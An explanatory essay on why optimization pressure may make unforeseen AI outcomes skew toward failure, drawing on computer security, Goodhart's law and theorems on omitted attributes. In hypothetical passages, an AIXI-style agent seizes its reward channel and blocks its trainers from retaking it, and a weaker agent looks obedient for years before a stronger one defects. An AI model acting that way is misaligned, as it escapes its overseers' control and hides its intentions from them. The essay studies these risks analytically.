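# Optimization pressure as a reason to expect unforeseen developments to favor AI failure

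## What is the argument, and why does it borrow from computer security?

The argument from optimization pressure is a reason to expect that developments nobody has thought of will favor AI failure, rather than being equally likely to help or hurt. Failure here means an outcome in which an AI system does grave and lasting damage to what people value. Many AI systems choose what to do by searching for whatever scores well on some measure. This search leads them to high-scoring situations, including some that their designers never examined, where a high score doesn't guarantee that people would like the result. If most of these unexamined situations are bad, then unforeseen developments in general are more likely to lead to failure.

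In *AI safety mindset*, a wiki page whose current text dates from August 2017, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses a suggestion that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber made at a conference. Schmidhuber had suggested that an AI with the goal of improving the compression of its sensory data would do science and create art. This has some appeal, because compressing data means finding patterns that allow a shorter description, and science and art both deal in patterns. Yudkowsky agreed that either activity might serve the goal better than doing nothing, but he argued that the AI would do far better by building devices that encrypt long streams of zeros and later reveal the key. Until the key is revealed, a million encrypted zeros look like a million coin tosses and take about a million bits to store. Afterwards, the AI can describe them in a line of text, and it can repeat the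 process for as long as it has materials. This thought experiment illustrates the worry but isn't evidence about real systems.

An *optimizer* is any process that searches many options and selects those that score high on some measure. That measure is its *objective*, which in Schmidhuber's example is the improvement in compression. Schmidhuber was hoping for science and art, so compression was a *proxy*, an objective that stands in for what people want but only partly matches it. The factory of encrypted zeros is an *unforeseen state*, a situation or course of action that the designers did not consider. *Optimization pressure* is the strength of the selection, for example the number of options that the optimizer compares before it chooses. With only three options (paint, run an experiment, do nothing), the proxy works as Schmidhuber expected, but it fails once the search is wide enough to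 include the factory.

Suppose a forecaster lists every way she can imagine AI development going and gives those scenarios a combined probability of 85 percent. The other 15 percent belongs to the *catch-all hypothesis*, "something not on my list". Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, find this idea in the work of the philosopher Abner Shimony, who in 1970 advised against assigning the catch-all a probability. They connect it with what Kyle Stanford calls unconceived alternatives, the rival theories that scientists have not yet thought of. On their account, the catch-all means only that every listed hypothesis is false. Proponents of the argument from optimization pressure want to add that many of the unlisted possibilities share a cause, a search for high scores, which makes them more likely to be failures.

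### The security mindset

Computer security deals with surprises that someone went looking for. In *Smart Water* (2005), the security technologist Bruce Schneier described a liquid containing a code unique to one household, which the owner paints on valuables so that the police can tell whose they are. Schneier joked that it would be better to paint it on someone else's valuables and then call the police. He reused the joke in *The Security Mindset* (2008) to illustrate a habit of thought. Good engineers, he wrote, think about how to make things work, while people with the security mindset ask how someone searching for a design's flaws could make it fail.

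Another of his cases came from a student in a security course at the University of Washington, who had collected her car from a dealership's service department by giving the attendant her last name. Most customers would enjoy the convenience, but she asked whether anyone who knew an owner's surname could drive off with the car. The procedure worked in every case the dealership had in mind, but it could fail in a case that only someone looking for weaknesses would think to try.

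Several readers objected under the essay that good engineers study failure all the time, and one pointed to a book by Henry Petroski on that theme. Another reader drew a sound distinction in reply. Engineers mostly study failures with unintelligent causes, such as a sideways force on a building, a flood that softens the soil, or lightning on a power line, while security professionals study failures that an intelligent party causes on purpose. The same reader added that it is often wiser to listen to the engineer, because accidents can be orders of magnitude more common than malicious misuse. That is a fair concession, and it means the value of the security mindset depends on whether anything is searching for the flaw.

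The liquid turned out to be useful. Almost three years after the first post, Schneier described in *SmartWater Works* a university study of more than 100 criminals, most of whom said that a sign announcing the product would deter them. The study was about theft, so it didn't address Schneier's trick of framing a neighbor. Still, a product can do its job despite an open vulnerability, and how often people exploit that vulnerability has to be investigated separately.

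Cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which computers identify users and authorize payments, show most clearly what a searcher adds to ordinary bad luck. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, written in the mid-1990s, the Cambridge computer scientists Anderson and Needham asked why protocols of two to five messages so often contained errors, and they blamed the environment. A programmer usually works with a machine that is more or less good and guards against Murphy's law, that anything that can go wrong will. On a network controlled by an enemy, the replies may be "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Anderson and Needham called the ordinary machine Murphy's computer and the hostile one Satan's.

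One of their cases concerns a large British bank that wanted its cash machines to keep working while its mainframes were busy overnight. The bank encrypted each customer's PIN and wrote it on the card's magnetic strip, but nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A thief with a card-encoding machine changed the account number on his own card to a stranger's, typed his own PIN and withdrew the stranger's money. A worn strip or a faulty reader would hardly ever make that change by accident, since most random errors would leave the card unusable, but the thief could make it every time. Designers of a prepaid electricity meter similarly protected the amount of money on each token but not the tariff, so a forger could set a price of a fraction of a cent per kilowatt hour and keep a meter running almost forever.

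Some attacks involve no broken part at all. In 1978 Needham and Michael Schroeder had published a protocol in which two parties, Alice and Bob, establish who they are by exchanging random numbers, each encrypted so that only the intended reader can open it. Seventeen years later Gavin Lowe found a hole:

1. Alice opens an honest session with Charlie and sends him her random number.
2. Charlie decrypts the message, encrypts it again for Bob and sends it on as if he were Alice.
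3. Bob replies with Alice's number and one of his own, in a form that only Alice can read.
4. Charlie forwards the reply unopened. Alice sees her own number in it, takes the message for Charlie's, and sends Bob's number back to Charlie.
5. Charlie gives Bob his number, and Bob concludes that he is talking to Alice.

The encryption was never broken, and everyone except Charlie followed the rules. Anderson and Needham compare such attacks to playing postal chess against two grandmasters at once and relaying each one's moves to the other. The fix was simply to put the parties' names in the messages. But ordinary use was unlikely to expose the flaw, however long it went on, because honest users have no reason to send that sequence of messages. A long record of safe operation under chance conditions is therefore weak evidence about how a system will operate when something is searching for its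 flaws. This is the main lesson that writers on AI take from computer security.

### From attackers to AI systems

Yudkowsky grants at the start that an AI system, unlike a thief, is not meant to be an adversary. If everything goes right, it should not be one, although he calls that a large "if".

He borrows the security mindset anyway because of what a designer claims by choosing an objective. A designer who predicts that a system will do X because X scores highest is claiming that no other available course of action scores higher, including those the designer has never thought of. One overlooked alternative with a higher score makes that claim false, much as one overlooked sequence of messages broke Needham and Schroeder's protocol. A capable system compares the alternatives by score, so it can arrive at the overlooked one without any ill will toward anyone.

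Yudkowsky's central case is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a general-purpose agent. AIXI is defined exactly, though no computer could run it because the definition calls for uncomputable operations. The agent receives a numerical reward through an input channel and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward. Hutter imagined that people would control the channel and train the agent by rewarding behavior they liked. His student Nick Hay pointed out that the agent would get more reward by seizing the channel, because it could then set the reward to its maximum and keep it there instead of relying on its trainers to provide it. The agent would score higher still by making sure that nobody could take the channel back.

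Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1 per step, that N steps remain, and that obedience earns 0.9 per step on average, or 0.9N in total. Suppose also that an attempt to seize the reward channel succeeds with probability p, earning the full reward from then on if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Ignoring the time the attempt takes, its expected reward is pN, which is more than obedience earns when p exceeds 0.9. A weak agent with poor chances therefore keeps pleasing its trainers, while a stronger agent with the same objective tries to seize the channel. The numbers are invented, but in a case like this the trainers could watch the weak agent for years and see only good behavior.

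Yudkowsky refuses to call the seizure a malfunction, because AIXI does what its formula specifies, just as every honest party in Lowe's attack did what the protocol specified. He likens the mistake to picturing the liquid only on its owner's valuables, and admits that the analogy is imperfect. The case is also limited as evidence about real machines. AIXI has unlimited computing power, which no real system has, and its objective consists only of the reward signal. Whether training gives any system such an objective is an open question.

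The comparison with attackers also raises the standard that a design has to meet. Yudkowsky puts the difference in terms from mathematical logic, as a metaphor:

- Ordinary engineering: there is a design *d* such that *d* stands up.
- Security: there is a design *d* such that, for every attack *a* within the opponents' reach, *d* survives *a*.

A bridge builder can stop after finding one design that stands. A security designer must also search for attacks on each candidate design, and cannot complete that search by trial. A thousand failed attacks justify some confidence but do not prove that the next one will fail. Applied to AI, the second condition would be roughly that every course of action the system can find either scores no higher than the conduct the designers intended or is one that people would accept.

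Formal proof does not remove the difficulty, as Yudkowsky shows with an imagined program that guards a 20-character password. Its builder has proved that it only ever answers "Yep" or "Nope". The proof is sound, but it covers only the behavior he modeled, and he overlooked how long the answers take. The program compares a guess with the password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so it takes slightly longer to refuse a guess with the right first letter. An attacker can use this delay to find the first letter, then each of the others in turn. If the password used only the 26 letters of the alphabet, there would be about 2 × 10^28 possible passwords, but the timing attack would need at most 520 different guesses, each repeated often enough to average out the noise. Attacks of this type are real; Yudkowsky mentions one from 2003 against the encryption that web servers use.

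A bridge also has to survive every load it will meet, so the contrast between bridges and attacks is a little too simple. But unlike an attacker, wind and traffic do not target the weakest joint, so an engineer can measure how strong they get and add a margin. The essay *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* extends a comparison by the computer scientist Stuart Russell to describe a bridge that, if its builders get it slightly wrong, may look for its own weak points and conceal them until it can bring itself down. According to the essay, ordinary faulty software does something stupid or stops, while a faulty optimizer may work hard toward some other target.

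That difference bears on whether designers can fix problems as they turn up. The essay quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thought only a rather incompetent designer would leave out a way to add new terms to the objective to prevent unforeseen bad behavior. His answer suits faults that arise by chance and stay the same until someone repairs them. The essay instead compares the problem to an intrusion into a government computer network, where the intruder is already inside and acting against the owners by the time anyone notices. LeCun's mechanism therefore works only if people can still use it after the system has found a gap in its objective.

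Yudkowsky borrows the scrutiny used in computer security, but he applies it to an AI's objective before he applies it to the AI's containment. He thinks that no containment designed by humans would reliably hold a system far more intelligent than its builders, so he would not stake safety on it. His first line of defense is an AI that is not searching for a way out. He offers a test: would this AI hurt people if it knew everything and could do anything? If so, its builders have made the wrong AI, even if they expect its search for harmful options to find none.

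### The four premises

Put in order, the argument has four premises.

1. Capable AI systems select by search, whether the system compares possible actions or a training process compares possible systems.
2. The search reaches unforeseen states.
3. In those states the objective and human values come apart.
4. Nothing equally strong pushes the other way.

If all four premises hold, more of the catch-all hypothesis's probability belongs on failure than on success. A forecaster who had split her 15 percent evenly would have reason to put more than 7.5 percent on failure, though the premises alone don't determine how much more. The third premise also has to be true in a strong form, because a departure from what the designers wanted counts as failure only if the damage is grave and lasting. A system that wastes electricity on encrypted zeros has departed from what its designers wanted, but it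 has not necessarily done that kind of damage.

Each premise needs a different kind of support. The first is a claim about how capable systems work, which researchers have to settle by studying them. The second is partly mathematical, and Scott Garrabrant's analysis of what selection does to a proxy bears on it. The best-known support for the third is Russell's claim that a system optimizing some variables will often push the ones left out of its objective to extreme values. The fourth compares two forces, so establishing it requires measuring what designers and defenders do as well as gathering evidence about AI systems. A defender is any human or machine that searches for flaws in an AI system in order to remove them. Yudkowsky's remark that a builder who misunderstands rockets should expect an explosion rather than a pleasant surprise belongs to a separate argument about errors in the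 forecaster's own model.

A reply printed below *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* lists several ways the danger might never arise, most of which deny one of the argument's premises. Powerful systems might be very capable without having explicit goals, which would undercut the first premise. The fourth would fail if each new generation of AI helped people become more capable, so that no system ever optimized much harder than they do. It would also fail if a series of quick repairs proved good enough, though the reply's author distrusts this suggestion because nobody has said what counts as a quick repair. The author also doubts that designers will face a strong adversary from the outset. In the author's view, the danger starts with a chance failure that then turns into adversarial search, so the designers' task is to make such failures very rare before any search is working against them.

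## Why does a search find states that chance would miss?

The second premise, that a search reaches unforeseen states, follows mostly from arithmetic. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained it with random numbers in *Optimization Amplifies* (2018).

If we draw one number from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the probability p that it exceeds 4 is about 0.003 percent, or roughly one in 30,000. (Garrabrant's figure is 0.006 percent, which also counts numbers below −4.) If we instead draw n numbers and keep only the largest, it falls short of 4 only if all n numbers do. Each number falls short with probability 1 − p, so the chance that the largest exceeds 4 is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

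| Numbers drawn | Chance that the largest exceeds 4 |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.003% |
| 100 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 27% |
| 100,000 | 96% |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% |

Every row uses the same bell curve, and only the amount of selection differs. *The power of selection* (2022), an essay, gives the rule of thumb that the best of n draws is about as extreme as a result with a one-in-n chance on a single draw. A designer can reasonably ignore a one-in-a-million state if the system acts at random, but not if the system compares a million options and that state scores highest.

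Drawing at random and keeping the best is also a crude way to search. Many optimizers improve a solution piece by piece, which can produce much higher scores. Suppose a score is the sum of 100 equal and independent parts, and the optimizer can judge each part separately. If it picks the best of 100 candidates for every part, it examines 10,000 candidates in total and ends up about 25 standard deviations above the average. Keeping the best of 10,000 complete solutions would put it just under 4 standard deviations above. The chance that a single random draw reaches 25 standard deviations is less than one in 10^137, so no feasible number of draws would produce such a score. Real problems seldom divide so neatly, but the example shows why a state's rarity under random sampling can be a poor guide to whether an optimizer will reach it.

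Garrabrant notes that none of this requires an adversary, because any optimization distorts small probabilities. He argues that reasoning about AI alignment therefore has to be more precise than reasoning about other high-stakes questions, and he illustrates this with a number problem. The number 82,000 uses only the digits 0 and 1 when written in base 2, 3, 4 or 5. Nobody has proved whether any number above 1 does so in base 6 as well, but a rough calculation of the odds suggests that none does, and a check of all numbers up to 2,000 digits found none. Garrabrant would trust the rough calculation even with the world at stake, and he would trust the same style of reasoning about an asteroid or a plague. He would not trust it about AI alignment, where strong selection can turn a 0.01 percent possibility into the likely result, so the gap between 99.99 percent and 100 percent matters.

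A reader objected in a comment that the puzzle counts against the post's argument, because the number either exists or doesn't, and building a superintelligence won't change that. The reader is right about the puzzle, and the objection also points to a limit of the argument. A search can only find states that exist, so if a design leaves no harmful state with a high score, more optimization pressure can't create one.

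### When a tiny change of objective reverses the result

In Garrabrant's other example, the numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One optimizer picks the number furthest from 0.499, and another picks the number furthest from 0.501. Their objectives are almost identical, but the first optimizer's ideal choice is 1, which is slightly further from 0.499 than 0 is, and the second's is 0.

With ten numbers to choose from, the difference hardly matters, because both optimizers will usually finish near one end, with about equal odds of either. For the 0.499 optimizer, only numbers above 0.998 are further from 0.499 than 0 is. If at least one of those turns up, the optimizer finishes at the top end. Otherwise, the numbers are spread evenly on both sides of 0.499 and either end is equally likely. The chance of finishing at the top is therefore 1 − ½ × 0.998^n, where n is the number of numbers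 to choose from. That is 51 percent for ten numbers and 93 percent for 1,000. With 10,000, the chance of finishing at the bottom is about one in a billion. The same figures apply to the 0.501 optimizer with the ends swapped.

Someone who tested both optimizers on batches of ten would need thousands of trials to tell them apart, and might reasonably conclude that the difference in objectives was harmless. That conclusion would be accurate for selection as weak as in the test, but badly misleading if applied to strong selection.

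But Garrabrant chose two objectives on either side of an exact tie at 0.5. If they had been 0.300 and 0.302, both optimizers would have moved toward 1 however hard they searched. So the example proves that a tiny error in the objective can reverse the outcome, but it doesn't show how often real errors fall so close to a tie. Theorems about slightly wrong objectives address that question more directly.

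### How much pressure is that?

The usual measure of optimization pressure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* uses it to measure how much optimization someone has done, as distinct from how much good it did. The calculation takes the natural logarithm of how many times more likely selection has made each outcome, then averages these logarithms, weighting each outcome by its probability after selection.

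For keeping the best of n draws, the standard formula comes from a short calculation. Call u the fraction of all draws that a given draw beats. Selection makes that draw n × u^(n−1) times as likely as before, and averaging the logarithm of this factor gives

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 10,000 the result is about 8.2. Ten times as many draws add only about 2.3, so strong selection can look modest on this measure. But going from 10,000 draws to 100,000 raises the chance of finding a number above 4 from 27 percent to 96 percent.

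*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula, which many researchers had treated as exact, gives only an upper limit on the divergence. The paper's simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Once the good output is nearly certain, further draws change almost nothing, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit. The formula is close to exact when the draws are very unlikely to repeat an output. The amount of pressure therefore depends on how much variety there is to select from as well as on the number of attempts.

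Two optimization methods can have different effects at the same KL divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared best-of-n selection with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs. At equal divergence, reinforcement learning had raised the proxy score less and had also caused less of the damage that comes from over-optimizing the proxy. Researchers still use this measure. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), for example, treats the divergence as a budget and examines how much of it a developer should use.

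### Which rare states become more likely?

A strong search makes high-scoring states more likely. Many harmful states score badly, so the search doesn't make every rare disaster likely.

Keeping the best of n random draws multiplies a state's probability by roughly n × u^(n−1), where u is the fraction of draws that score lower than that state. With ten draws, states in roughly the top 23 percent by score become more likely, and the rest become less likely. With 10,000 draws, only about the top 0.1 percent become more likely. If a harmful state turns up once in 10,000 random draws and has the highest score of all, the best of 10,000 draws will be that state about 63 percent of the time. If its score is average, keeping the best of just ten draws cuts its chance from one in 10,000 to about one in 500,000, and stronger selection practically eliminates it.

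Developers rely on this second effect. Beirami and colleagues explain that a language model may give answers that break safety rules, and that best-of-n selection can steer it toward better ones if the scoring method penalizes such answers. In their two-output example, the chance of the bad output falls to 1 in 2^n, which is less than one in a thousand after ten draws. But they also cite research that uses best-of-n for jailbreaking, or getting a model to break its safety rules. The same procedure makes harmful answers rarer or more common depending on what the user selects for.

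A search can also find good states that nobody had imagined. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, played the champion Lee Sedol in a five-game match of Go. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth row, where human tradition strongly discouraged playing so early. According to Envisioning's *Move 37*, professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, and AlphaGo's network estimated the chance that a human would choose it at about one in 10,000. The move helped AlphaGo win the game.

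Google DeepMind describes AlphaGo as two neural networks combined with a search. One network, trained first on expert human games and then on games against other versions of itself, proposed moves, while the other predicted the winner. A program that only imitated experts would almost never have played move 37. AlphaGo could play it because the search also evaluated where each move would lead. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* argues that the move's estimated value must have been very high for the search to choose it, because humans were so unlikely to play it.

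Garrabrant worries about this same mechanism, which here produced something Lee called creative. Go is a favorable case, though, because winning under the rules was exactly what AlphaGo's designers wanted. The program could wrongly predict that a position would lead to a win, but a position that did lead to one could not disappoint them.

*Don't over-optimize things* gives an invented travel example in which further search leads to a worse plan. Bob wants to get Alice to a hotel in another city as quickly as possible. He first thinks of a taxi or a train, which are unusually good options among all the ways of getting between cities. As he keeps searching for faster ones, he arrives at clearing the street for a private jet and having Alice skydive onto the hotel roof with an instructor. This plan is faster but plainly worse for Alice. Bob's early ideas were good partly because his ordinary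 knowledge of travel had filtered them before he compared any times. The further he searched, the more he relied on travel time, which leaves out most of that knowledge.

Move 37 and the skydiving plan are both unforeseen states that a search found because they scored highly. They differ in how well the score matched what people wanted at that extreme, which the best-of-n formula does not specify. Suppose a fraction q of the highest-scoring states are harmful, and that these score no better or worse than the harmless ones. More search makes the system more likely to reach one of the highest-scoring states, but the chance that the state it reaches is harmful is still q. If q is 1 percent, even a perfect search causes harm 1 percent of the time. The argument from optimization pressure therefore needs its third premise, that objectives and human values diverge in the states a search reaches,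 to provide a reason to think q is large.

### Four ways that a proxy can fail

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the thing it stands for once someone optimizes it. The name comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar observation about statistical regularities in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide it into four variants:

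- Regressional: selecting for a high proxy also selects for the error in the proxy. A team that recruits basketball players by height alone gets tall players who are not the best ones available.
- Extremal: at extreme values, the proxy and the goal no longer have the relationship that people observed at ordinary values. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for, so its readings stop being a good guide to the damage.
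- Causal: someone changes the proxy in a way that bypasses the goal. A teacher who alters the grades raises them without anybody learning more.
- Adversarial: another agent with different aims exploits the choice of proxy. In a possibly apocryphal story, British officials in India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

The basketball example comes from *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on. The other three are Manheim and Garrabrant's own.

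Regressional error is unavoidable with any imperfect proxy, but it ordinarily leads to disappointment rather than failure. Suppose that a proxy equals the goal plus random noise, and that both follow bell curves of the same width. The option with the highest proxy score out of 1,000 will have a true value about 2.3 standard deviations above average, and the best out of a million about 3.4. In each case the proxy score is about twice the true value, but more selection still gives a better result. If enormous errors are common enough, however, overoptimization can become useless or even harmful, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a critique of Garrabrant's original list, doubts that the regressional variant belongs under Goodhart's law.

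The argument relies mainly on the extremal variant, according to which a proxy that worked in the situations designers examined will fail in high-scoring situations they didn't, as compression would in Schmidhuber's example once the search included the factory of encrypted zeros. *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because the system's behavior can change sharply with little or no warning. A correction based on past errors would help with the noisy proxy above, but it may not help in a region nobody has examined.

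Causal failure gives systems that can interfere with their own measure, such as an agent that seizes its reward channel, a second way to reach states that chance would miss. Adversarial failure would make the argument even stronger, but it requires an agent with its own aims, and a system that only picks the highest score need not have any.

Even the extremal variant doesn't settle whether the surprise will be good or bad. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, the goal equals the proxy plus a constant x up to some threshold, and the proxy plus a different constant y beyond it. When the search crosses the threshold, people get less than they expected if y is smaller than x, and more if y is larger. A proponent of the argument therefore also has to explain why crossing such thresholds would usually make things worse. Russell attempts this with his claim about the variables that an objective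 leaves out.

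## When does optimizing some variables push the others to extremes?

Russell made his claim in a November 2014 discussion on Edge.org. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, had argued that talk of machines taking over the world was a kind of religious story that harmed engineering. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, replied that the concern was machines that make very good decisions in pursuit of the wrong objective, not machine consciousness. He wrote that a system optimizing a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that if people care about one of those variables, they may find the result highly undesirable. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

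Russell wrote that optimizing some variables "often" pushes the others to extremes, and he gave no proof. In the same reply, he said that a warning about AI needs only a convincing argument for a possibility that is more than infinitesimal. The argument from optimization pressure needs more, because its third premise has to hold in a good share of the states a search reaches. Some retellings omit the "often". For example, getAbstract's summary of one of Russell's talks calls it a mathematical result that hard optimization of an incomplete objective pushes the ignored variables to extremes. There is such a result, but it depends on several assumptions, and the claim can fail without them.

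Russell applied the idea to existing systems in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. According to *Book Review* (2020), he traces current problems with AI to systems that optimize one easily described quantity instead of the full range of human values, and he expects superintelligent systems to have the same problem. One of his regular examples is a social media feed that maximizes clicks. Its objective leaves out users' political opinions, but it can get more clicks by making users more predictable, which Russell thinks pushes those opinions toward extremes. We would need empirical evidence, not just the mathematics, to know whether feeds have had this effect.

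### A shared budget

Suppose a town has 10 million dollars to divide among clinics, schools and parks. If it spends x₁, x₂ and x₃ million on them, the value to its residents is √x₁ + √x₂ + √x₃. Because of the square roots, each extra million spent on any one of them does less good than the one before, so the best plan is to spend 3.33 million on each, which has a value of 5.48.

Now suppose the town gives the budget to an optimizer whose objective counts only clinics and schools. The highest score comes from spending 5 million on each and nothing on parks, which lowers the value to residents to 4.47. If the objective counts only clinics, they get all 10 million and the value falls to 3.16. Neither objective penalizes spending on parks, but moving money from parks to clinics always raises the score, so the optimizer does this until the parks have none.

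The table follows the first of these optimizers from a starting budget of 1 million for clinics, 1 million for schools and 8 million for parks.

| Clinics and schools (each) | Parks | Proxy score | Value to residents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.83 |
| 2 | 6 | 2.83 | 5.28 |
| 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.65 | 5.48 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.00 | 5.41 |
| 4.9 | 0.2 | 4.43 | 4.87 |
| 5 | 0 | 4.47 | 4.47 |

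Until the split is even, the proxy score and the value to residents rise together, so anyone watching would conclude that the optimizer was doing a good job. After that, the proxy score keeps rising while the value to residents falls, and much of the damage comes at the end. The last step in the table raises the proxy score by only 1 percent but accounts for about 40 percent of the fall from the best value. An optimizer that stopped slightly short of the maximum would do much less harm. The exact figures depend on the square roots, which are steepest near zero, so residents lose more when the last park closes than when one of many does.

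The result changes if we remove the shared budget. Suppose that clinics, schools and parks each have a separate fund of 3.33 million and that the law forbids transfers. The town currently spends 1 million each on clinics and schools and 2 million on parks, which gives residents a value of 3.41. The same optimizer would raise spending on clinics and schools to 3.33 million each and would gain nothing by changing spending on parks, so the value would rise to 5.07. The parks could also benefit, for example if every new school opened its grounds to the public.

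So it matters whether changing the ignored variable frees something the optimizer can use. Many things people value compete for the same land, energy or time. A stronger search may also connect variables that used to be separate. If there is a legal loophole for spending park money on clinics, a wide enough search may find it. This is a reason to expect Russell's claim to hold more often as optimization pressure grows, though only where such an exchange is possible.

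### Two theorems about omitted attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned this reasoning into theorems. Their paper first appeared in 2020 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. In their model, a human wants to improve the world but can act only through a robot, which stands for any AI system. They assume that:

- L attributes describe the world, and the human's utility, a number for how good a state is, rises with every one of them.
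- A cost function, which also rises with every attribute, limits which states are possible. It plays the part of the town's budget.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The robot's objective depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and rises with each of those J.
- The robot changes the world gradually, passing only through possible states, and eventually pushes its objective as high as it can go.

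The utility, the cost and the objective also have to be continuous, meaning that they never jump.

According to Theorem 1, if the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the objective omits is at its minimum in that state. To prove this, suppose that an omitted attribute were still above its minimum. The robot could lower it slightly and use the resources this frees to raise an attribute that the objective includes. The objective would then be higher, so the earlier state could not have been final.

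Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that this is not surprising and "may not even be suboptimal". Sven Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) gives a simple case in which an extreme value is best. Two attributes x and y can add up to at most 5, and the true value is x + 2y. An objective that counts only y pushes x to its minimum, but this also maximizes the true value, because each unit of y is worth twice as much as a unit of x.

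Theorem 2 in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell addresses when the robot is certain to drive utility down to a given level u or lower, however low u is. The answer depends on a condition called compactness. Ignoring the floors, the states that the cost function allows and whose utility is at least u must form a closed and bounded set for every u. Roughly, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. This condition holds if and only if, for every u, every objective of the kind described and every omitted attribute, a low enough floor on that attribute guarantees that full optimization leaves utility at u or below.

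For example, suppose that x and y can add up to at most 10 and that utility is −2^(−x) − 2^(−y), so each unit that an attribute loses doubles the harm from that attribute. The best state has 5 of each, which gives a utility of −1/16. If the objective counts only x, the robot lowers y to its floor. With a floor of −10, utility falls to about −1,000, and with a floor of −20, to about −1,000,000. In the town, by contrast, spending cannot go below zero, so no objective that leaves out parks or schools can bring the value below 3.16.

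Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the objective. As the system optimizes these two, true utility rises, levels off and then drops quickly. Whichever two attributes the designers choose, it eventually falls below its starting level. The numbers are invented, so the example illustrates the model but isn't evidence about any real website.

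In the reviews on NeurIPS's page for *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), one reviewer welcomed the paper as a formal version of Russell's claim. Another warned that a hurried reader could think the results are deeper than they are, because they depend heavily on the assumption that everything rises with every attribute. This reviewer paraphrased Theorem 2 as little more than a statement that moving very far does unlimited damage unless it is possible to move very far without doing unlimited damage. That is a little harsh, but it correctly identifies where the conclusion comes from. The attributes share a budget because the cost rises with every one of them, and the town with three separate funds shows what happens without a shared budget.

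### When is the extreme worse than today?

Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain why proxies fail. To show that it is too weak, he gives an example with two goods, happiness x and beauty y. Neither can fall below zero, 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20, and the true value is x + y. An optimizer that counts only happiness ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. The total falls from 6 to about 4.25 if the world started with 3 of each, but rises from 4 if it started with 2 of each. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether people end up worse off than they began.

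The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit, and a proxy can do damage even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth's condition, Actual Balance, holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. By Theorem 1, optimization will then eventually make the world worse than it is now. In the town, when the objective leaves out parks, no budget with zero for parks is worth more than 4.47. If the town now spends 3 million each on clinics and schools and 4 million on parks, the value is 5.46 and the condition holds. If it spends half a million each on clinics and schools and 9 million on parks, the value is only 4.41, and the condition fails because closing every park and moving the money to clinics and schools could be a slight improvement.

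People can judge this without knowing the whole utility function, by asking whether the objective omits anything whose loss no other gain could make up for. Breathable air is an obvious candidate for a system with enough control over the physical world, which gives some support to the third premise of the argument from optimization pressure. It is much harder to name a candidate for a system that only chooses songs. Actual Balance also establishes only that things end up worse than today, which need not amount to failure.

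The theorems describe the long run and give no timescale. Neth acknowledges this by quoting John Maynard Keynes's remark that "in the long run we are all dead", though he thinks it would be foolish to rely on dying before proxies fail. Forecasting a particular decade would require a separate estimate of how fast the optimization proceeds.

### Can people intervene in time?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study alternatives to giving the robot a fixed objective and leaving. One is to make the robot hold every omitted attribute constant. If the objective values the remaining attributes as the human does, any gain in the objective is then an equal gain in the human's utility. A NeurIPS reviewer pointed out a problem with this in a world that changes by itself. If a tree is growing and the objective omits its height, the robot has to keep cutting the tree to keep its height constant.

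Another remedy is for the human to check the state of the world at regular intervals and then keep the objective, replace it, or switch the robot off. This alone guarantees very little, because the robot could destroy an enormous amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in an included one. The only safe choice in that worst case is to switch the robot off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only when it uses all the resources this frees.

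The human can then choose objectives by *sensitivity*, which is how much utility an attribute adds per unit of cost. When the town starts with 1 million dollars for clinics, 1 million for schools and 8 million for parks, another dollar does almost three times as much good in a clinic or school as in a park. An objective that counts clinics and schools is therefore safe until the split is even and the three sensitivities are equal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that utility rises near the current state if the objective contains the most sensitive attributes, so the human can raise utility in a series of small steps, choosing a new objective for each. This works only if the robot changes the world no faster than the human can react and does not interfere with the human's ability to change its objective.

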